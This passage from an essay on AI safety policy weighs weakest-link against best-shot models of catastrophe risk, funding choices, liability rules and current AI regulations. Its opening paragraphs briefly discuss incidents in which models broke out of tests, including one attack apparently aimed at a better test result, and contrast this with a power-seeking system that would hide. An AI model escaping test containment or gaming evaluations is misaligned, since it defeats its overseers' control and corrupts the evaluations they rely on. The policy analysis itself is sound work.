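This effect can be large. Suppose a careful developer runs 1,000 risky tests, of which 0.4 per cent go wrong, and discloses nine incidents in ten. A careless one runs 100, of which 2 per cent go wrong, and discloses one in ten. The public will hear of 3.6 incidents on average at the careful developer and 0.2 at the careless one, although each of the careful developer's tests is one-fifth as likely to go wrong. We can therefore infer very little about xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral from their absence from the list.

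The incidents do count against the view that a weakest-link world would be safe because every frontier developer can be trusted to control its AI, since the most highly rated developers had trouble keeping their models inside a test. They also weaken the case for any plan that relies on one of these companies as a guardian.

Irregular was involved in two of the cases, Meta's and Google's. The two developers compete and have different safety grades, but both depended on this outside company, so their failures can have a common cause. Shared causes make developers more likely to fail together, which hurts most under a best-shot rule. A developer's competence also includes that of its suppliers, which is hard to see from outside. The index rightly gives companies credit for letting outsiders test their models, but an outside test is also one more place where a mistake can happen.

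Two cases are too few to conclude that Irregular is worse than other testers. Few companies do this work, and one that tests models for several large developers will be involved in more incidents than one that tests for a single client, even if both are equally careful.

None of these break-ins was a catastrophe, so they can't settle which rule would govern one. Someone who believes in the weakest-link rule can say that the models weren't yet able to do irreversible harm, while someone who rejects it can say that the world coped with failures at four developers in one year. Both would have predicted the same record, so it should barely change anyone's mind about the rule. Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, which is mildly reassuring, but the attack seems to have been aimed at getting a better test result, and a system trying to take power would have had much more reason to hide.

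## Should effort go to the least competent developers or to the best?

Funders of AI safety have to decide where to spend their money without knowing the aggregation rule or the alignment difficulty. Suppose that five developers above the dangerous-capability threshold have competences of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and that a funder can pay for three more points of competence. The funder thinks that the alignment difficulty d is 4, 7 or 10. It assigns a 60 per cent probability to the weakest-link rule and 40 per cent to the best-shot rule.

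If all three points go to the worst developer, its score rises from 2 to 5 and the lowest score rises to 4, which is the score of the next-worst developer. This makes an unsafe world safe only if the rule is weakest-link and d = 4. If the points go to the best developer, its score rises from 9 to 10, the top of the scale. This helps only if the rule is best-shot and d = 10. At d = 7, three extra points don't affect whether the world is safe under either rule, because a best-shot world is already safe and a weakest-link world needs 11 points to become safe.

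An optimistic funder with a credence of 0.6 in the weakest-link rule might give the three difficulties probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Money for the worst developer then has a 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and money for the best has a 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 chance. A pessimistic funder with the same credence in the rule, but probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, gets 0.06 for the worst developer and 0.16 for the best. The optimist should therefore fund the worst developer, and the pessimist should fund the best. The optimist should switch only if its credence in the weakest-link rule is below 40 per cent, and the pessimist only if its credence is above 80 per cent.

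If every point costs the same, however, neither funder has to choose between the worst developer and the best, because two points are enough to bring the worst up to 4, which leaves one for the best. The table gives the rise in the world's chance of safety, in percentage points. The last two columns use the S-shaped curve instead of the sharp threshold, so extra competence helps a little at every difficulty.

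| Use of the money | Optimist, threshold | Pessimist, threshold | Optimist, curve | Pessimist, curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All to the worst | 18 | 6 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| All to the best | 8 | 16 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Two points to the worst, one to the best | 26 | 22 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

A funder has to choose when it can't afford to help both. With a sharp threshold, a funder that can afford only one point should give it to the best developer under either belief, because raising the worst from 2 to 3 changes nothing at any of the three difficulties. The best developer's last point may also cost more than the other points. If it takes a scientific breakthrough that uses up the whole budget, the funder must again compare 18 with 8, or 6 with 16.

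The example also leaves out spillovers. The best developer might use the money to discover a method that the worst one then adopts. If adoption would bring the worst developer up to at least 4, and the chance of adoption is above 56 per cent, the optimist should fund the best developer instead. That chance depends largely on how much the method costs to use.

Public funding for alignment may also replace work that companies would have done themselves, Guest and colleagues warn. If the worst developer receives three points and cuts its own effort by one, it ends up at 4 and the grant still works, but if it cuts its effort by two, it ends up at 3 and the grant achieves nothing. Rivals may also race faster once safety research makes racing less dangerous.

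Finally, multiplying the probabilities assumes that the rule and the difficulty are unrelated. Alignment might be hard because AI advances too fast for people to keep up, and rapid progress would also make it harder for a guardian to protect everyone. If the best-shot rule has only a 20 per cent chance of holding when d = 10, the pessimist's figure for the best developer falls from 0.16 to 0.08, slightly above the 0.06 for the worst.

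### Cash or tools for the worst developer?

Economists have studied a similar problem in foreign aid. Suppose two countries are fighting a contagious disease, and the smaller of their programmes determines how well both are protected. The rich country can help the poor one with money (an income transfer) or with something the programme needs, such as medical teams (an in-kind transfer). In *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007) built on a model by Vicary and Sandler to set out a theory of these transfers, and tested it in a laboratory.

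In the theory, each country divides its wealth between its own consumption, c, and its programme. It wants to maximise

c^(1−a) × G^a

where G is the size of the smaller programme and a is the share of its wealth that a country acting freely would spend on protection. Without aid, the poor country spends that share and the rich one matches it, since anything more would be wasted. The next table shows G when a is one half and the two countries have nine units of wealth between them.

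| Poor country's wealth | No aid | Cash | In kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the poor country has four of the nine units, the rich country gains nothing by giving. When the poor country has two, the rich country gives one unit, and the form of the gift makes no difference. When the poor country has only one, in-kind aid produces more protection, because the rich country pays for both programmes and the poor country spends all its own wealth on consumption. The rich country need not be altruistic in any of these cases, since it gives only when the gift leaves it better off.

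Lei and colleagues tested the theory with 140 students in New Zealand, who played 30 rounds in fixed pairs. Each pair started with 10 units, split either 6.25 to 3.75 or 8.25 to 1.75. Lei and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cash and in-kind aid should have worked equally well. In practice, in-kind aid produced more of the shared good when the gap was large, and cash produced more when the gap was small. When the richer players could choose, they preferred to give in kind even where cash would have served them better.

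The experiment mildly supports giving the worst AI developers tools rather than money, because the gap between developers is large, at least in their grades. A stronger reason is that AI companies compete, unlike the countries in the model. A careless company could spend a cash grant on chips, whereas testing software, monitoring tools or visiting safety engineers would be harder to divert. The company could still cut its own safety budget in response, as the poorest country does in the table. Competition also makes rivals unlikely donors. The rich country loses only what it gives, but an AI company that improves a rival's product may also lose customers, so governments and foundations are more plausible sources of help.

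Cheaper tools can also help without a transfer. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, study contributors who know their own costs but not one another's. Under the weakest-link rule, all of them benefit if even one becomes likely to face lower costs. Varian's model, in which costs are known, gives an idea of the size of the effect. In the earlier example, halving the reluctant developer's costs raises safety in the best weakest-link equilibrium from 75 to 87.5 per cent, but halving the eager developer's costs changes nothing.

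*The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic study of the response to COVID-19, reports that Vicary and Sandler showed in-kind transfers can raise the level of a shared good when countries have no treaty. It adds that researchers have not yet included such transfers in their analysis of treaties, even though countries sent one another masks and ventilators during the pandemic. There is therefore little theory for predicting how well an AI agreement would work if it combined required standards with free tools, which is probably the most natural form for such an agreement.

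### Fines, standards and limits

If a company refuses to use the tools, governments can turn to the law. Varian shows that the right kind of liability depends on the aggregation rule. When efforts add up, the law should impose a fine equal to everyone else's losses on the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply. If the eager developer must pay 4, the reluctant one's loss, whenever the system fails, it acts as if safety were worth 14 to it instead of 10. It then raises safety from 90 to 93 per cent, the best level for the two jointly.

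The same fine has no effect under the weakest-link rule, because the reluctant developer still stops at 75 per cent. Strict liability, which makes each developer compensate the other for any failure, is not enough either, because a company that expects full compensation has no reason of its own to take care. This is harmless when one developer should do all the work, but the weakest-link rule requires both to contribute.

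Varian's answer is a negligence rule. A court sets a level of due care, and after a failure only a developer that fell below it pays. In the example, the best joint level is 1.95 units of effort each, which gives 86 per cent safety. If the reluctant developer does less, it risks paying the eager one's loss of 10, so it prefers to meet the standard. Neither developer gains by exceeding it. Other equilibria remain possible, but developers know from the standard which one to aim for. This fits the Vienna experiment, in which weakest-link groups did far better when they knew the threshold.

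Both kinds of liability work only if courts still function after the failure and the company can pay. Neither condition would hold after a global catastrophe, so authorities would have to enforce a standard of care before the AI becomes dangerous. Under the licensing that Guest and colleagues favour, a regulator could block a deployment that is riskier than society will accept.

The standard also has to be high enough. A binding minimum of 4 makes a weakest-link world safe at d = 4 but not at d = 7.

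Limits on who may pass the dangerous-capability threshold raise the floor without making anyone more competent. Keeping the worst developer below the threshold raises the floor from 2 to 4, as much as adding two points to its competence would. If d = 7, keeping out all but the best developer would be enough, while no realistic amount of training or tools might raise the floor that far in time. Guest and colleagues favour blocking malicious actors' access to large computing clusters, restricting the open release of the most powerful models, and protecting models from theft. However, such limits concentrate power, and under a best-shot rule they could shut out a company that would have made the decisive discovery.

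### Backing the best developer

If the best-shot model holds, the obvious step is to fund research. Guest and colleagues advise public funders to choose alignment work that reduces large risks a lot relative to how much it improves the product. Companies already pay for work that makes AI more useful, because they can sell the result. Work that mainly prevents catastrophes is more likely to lack funding, so a public grant is less likely to pay for work that would have happened anyway.

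A second approach is to help a careful leader stay ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that the further ahead a leader is in a continuing race, the less incentive it has to trade safety for speed. A government could widen the gap by helping the leader guard its secrets or by restricting chip sales to rivals. This makes most sense under the first-finisher rule, and under the best-shot rule if a guardian needs time to build defences.

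Protecting the lead of the most careful company depends on picking the right one. After a change of management or a funding crisis, that company may become careless while its lead is still protected. A public research grant is easier to withdraw or redirect than this kind of protection. Restrictions on rivals may also provoke them to race harder, particularly if they are in another country.

### Whom do today's rules reach?

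Most current rules for advanced AI target the largest developers. Examples are the European Union's duties for general-purpose models, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the White House accord of September 2026. A rule for large companies covers the least competent developer of dangerous AI if only large companies have such AI. Whether it does depends on how the rule defines "large" and where that developer is.

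The EU's AI Act applies its threshold to the model, presuming that it poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The law can therefore reach Mistral or a Chinese developer as well as the American leaders, although it is harder to enforce against a company with no business in Europe.

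A fixed computing threshold is a poor guide to danger if training becomes more efficient. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ calculations, and a dangerous system takes 4 × 10²⁵ to train today. If the amount needed halves every year, developers will be able to train that system with 10²⁵ calculations in two years, and with fewer after that. Retraining somebody else's open model to remove its safeguards may take much less computing.

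New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also considers size, placing its main duties on frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small firms the paperwork, and most of them have no dangerous AI. But a company that gives its models away can have a very capable model and little revenue. Open models trail the leading models by a few months, which suggests that such a company could cross the dangerous-capability threshold soon after the leaders.

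Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reports, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories include less careful companies, since xAI had the lowest grade of any American developer in the Future of Life Institute's index. If only American companies have dangerous AI, the accord could therefore improve safety at the least competent developer, provided the signatories keep it. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not sign, so the accord will not cover the least competent developer once one of them has dangerous AI and is less competent than every signatory.

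In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published the same month, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which is an endorsement but not a commitment. Mark Zuckerberg implied that Meta saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

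The evaluators will thus begin at the two companies with the best safety grades. That is useful under a best-shot or first-finisher rule, but it does nothing for the floor until the worst developers accept them too. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- they trust one another
- they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't
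- a company gains little by exploiting the others' restraint
- they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates

Evaluators can build trust by letting a company see whether its rivals are keeping their promises, but they don't change what a company gains by breaking away. Coordination on pace and a global agreement, the second and third steps, would have to address that gain, so they matter more than the first step in a weakest-link world. They are also the steps that no company can take alone.

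Blomquist and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that an effort to include everyone will dilute the responsibility of the most powerful developers and states. They also discuss the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, whose members gain so much from a public good that they provide it whatever others do. A few powerful states might adopt and enforce AI standards for their own benefit and protect the rest of the world too. This works under a best-shot rule, but under a weakest-link rule those states would also have to help, persuade or stop the least competent developer elsewhere, because their own restraint alone can't provide safety.

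### When help makes things worse

Sharing safety methods can bring more developers over the dangerous-capability threshold. Guest and colleagues describe several ways alignment work might advance capabilities more than it advances safeguards. It can make existing AI more useful for research, reveal how to build stronger systems, attract people and money to the field, or supply resources that a company diverts to capabilities.

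Suppose the developer with a score of 2 is still below the threshold, so the floor is 4. A shared method raises its competence to 3, but also makes its AI capable enough to cross the threshold. The floor falls to 3, and a weakest-link world with d = 4 becomes unsafe even though the developer is now more competent. If the method had raised its competence to 4 or more, the floor would have stayed at 4. The danger is greatest with methods that add a lot of capability and only a little safety, and with developers just below the threshold.

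Guest and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive findings only with groups that work on reducing risk, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. That helps keep newcomers from lowering the minimum level of safety competence, but it also withholds the findings from careless developers already above the threshold, who need them most in a weakest-link world. Monitoring tools and incident plans don't pose this dilemma because they do little for capability, so they are the safest things to share.

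Guest and colleagues also worry that a method could create a false sense of security even if it has no effect on capability. A government might relax its supervision because every company has adopted a respected technique, even though some apply it badly. Guest and colleagues recommend using external auditors and keeping the ability to withdraw or change a system after release.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supply chain in which one company creates a general-purpose AI and a second, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use. The creator sets the product's initial level of safety, the specialist can raise it further, and the two share the revenue. In this model, a weak minimum standard that applies only to the specialist can reduce the final level of safety.

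To see why, suppose the product earns 2 for every unit of final safety, the companies split the earnings equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The creator moves first.

| Regulation | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
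| Creator must reach 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without regulation, the creator invests in safety because the specialist wouldn't make up for it if it didn't. Once the law requires the specialist to deliver 0.9, the creator can invest nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work. The product becomes less safe than it was with no law at all. Standards for both companies prevent this, and in the example they leave both better off, because each can count on the other to do its part. (The example fixes the split of revenue. In the full model the companies bargain over it after they learn the rules, and Laufer and colleagues still find that weak standards can backfire in a wide range of cases.)

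This model describes suppliers and customers, so it doesn't predict what rival frontier developers will do if a law covers only some of them. It does support the decision by the EU and New York to put duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models, and it gives governments a reason not to regulate only the uses of AI.

The model's simplest version also assumes that the specialist can add safety but never remove it. That assumption fails for open AI models, because a downstream developer can remove their safeguards. Rules for open models would therefore need to cover whoever retrains them or restrict what creators may release, since a regulator may be unable to find an anonymous developer who has already downloaded one.
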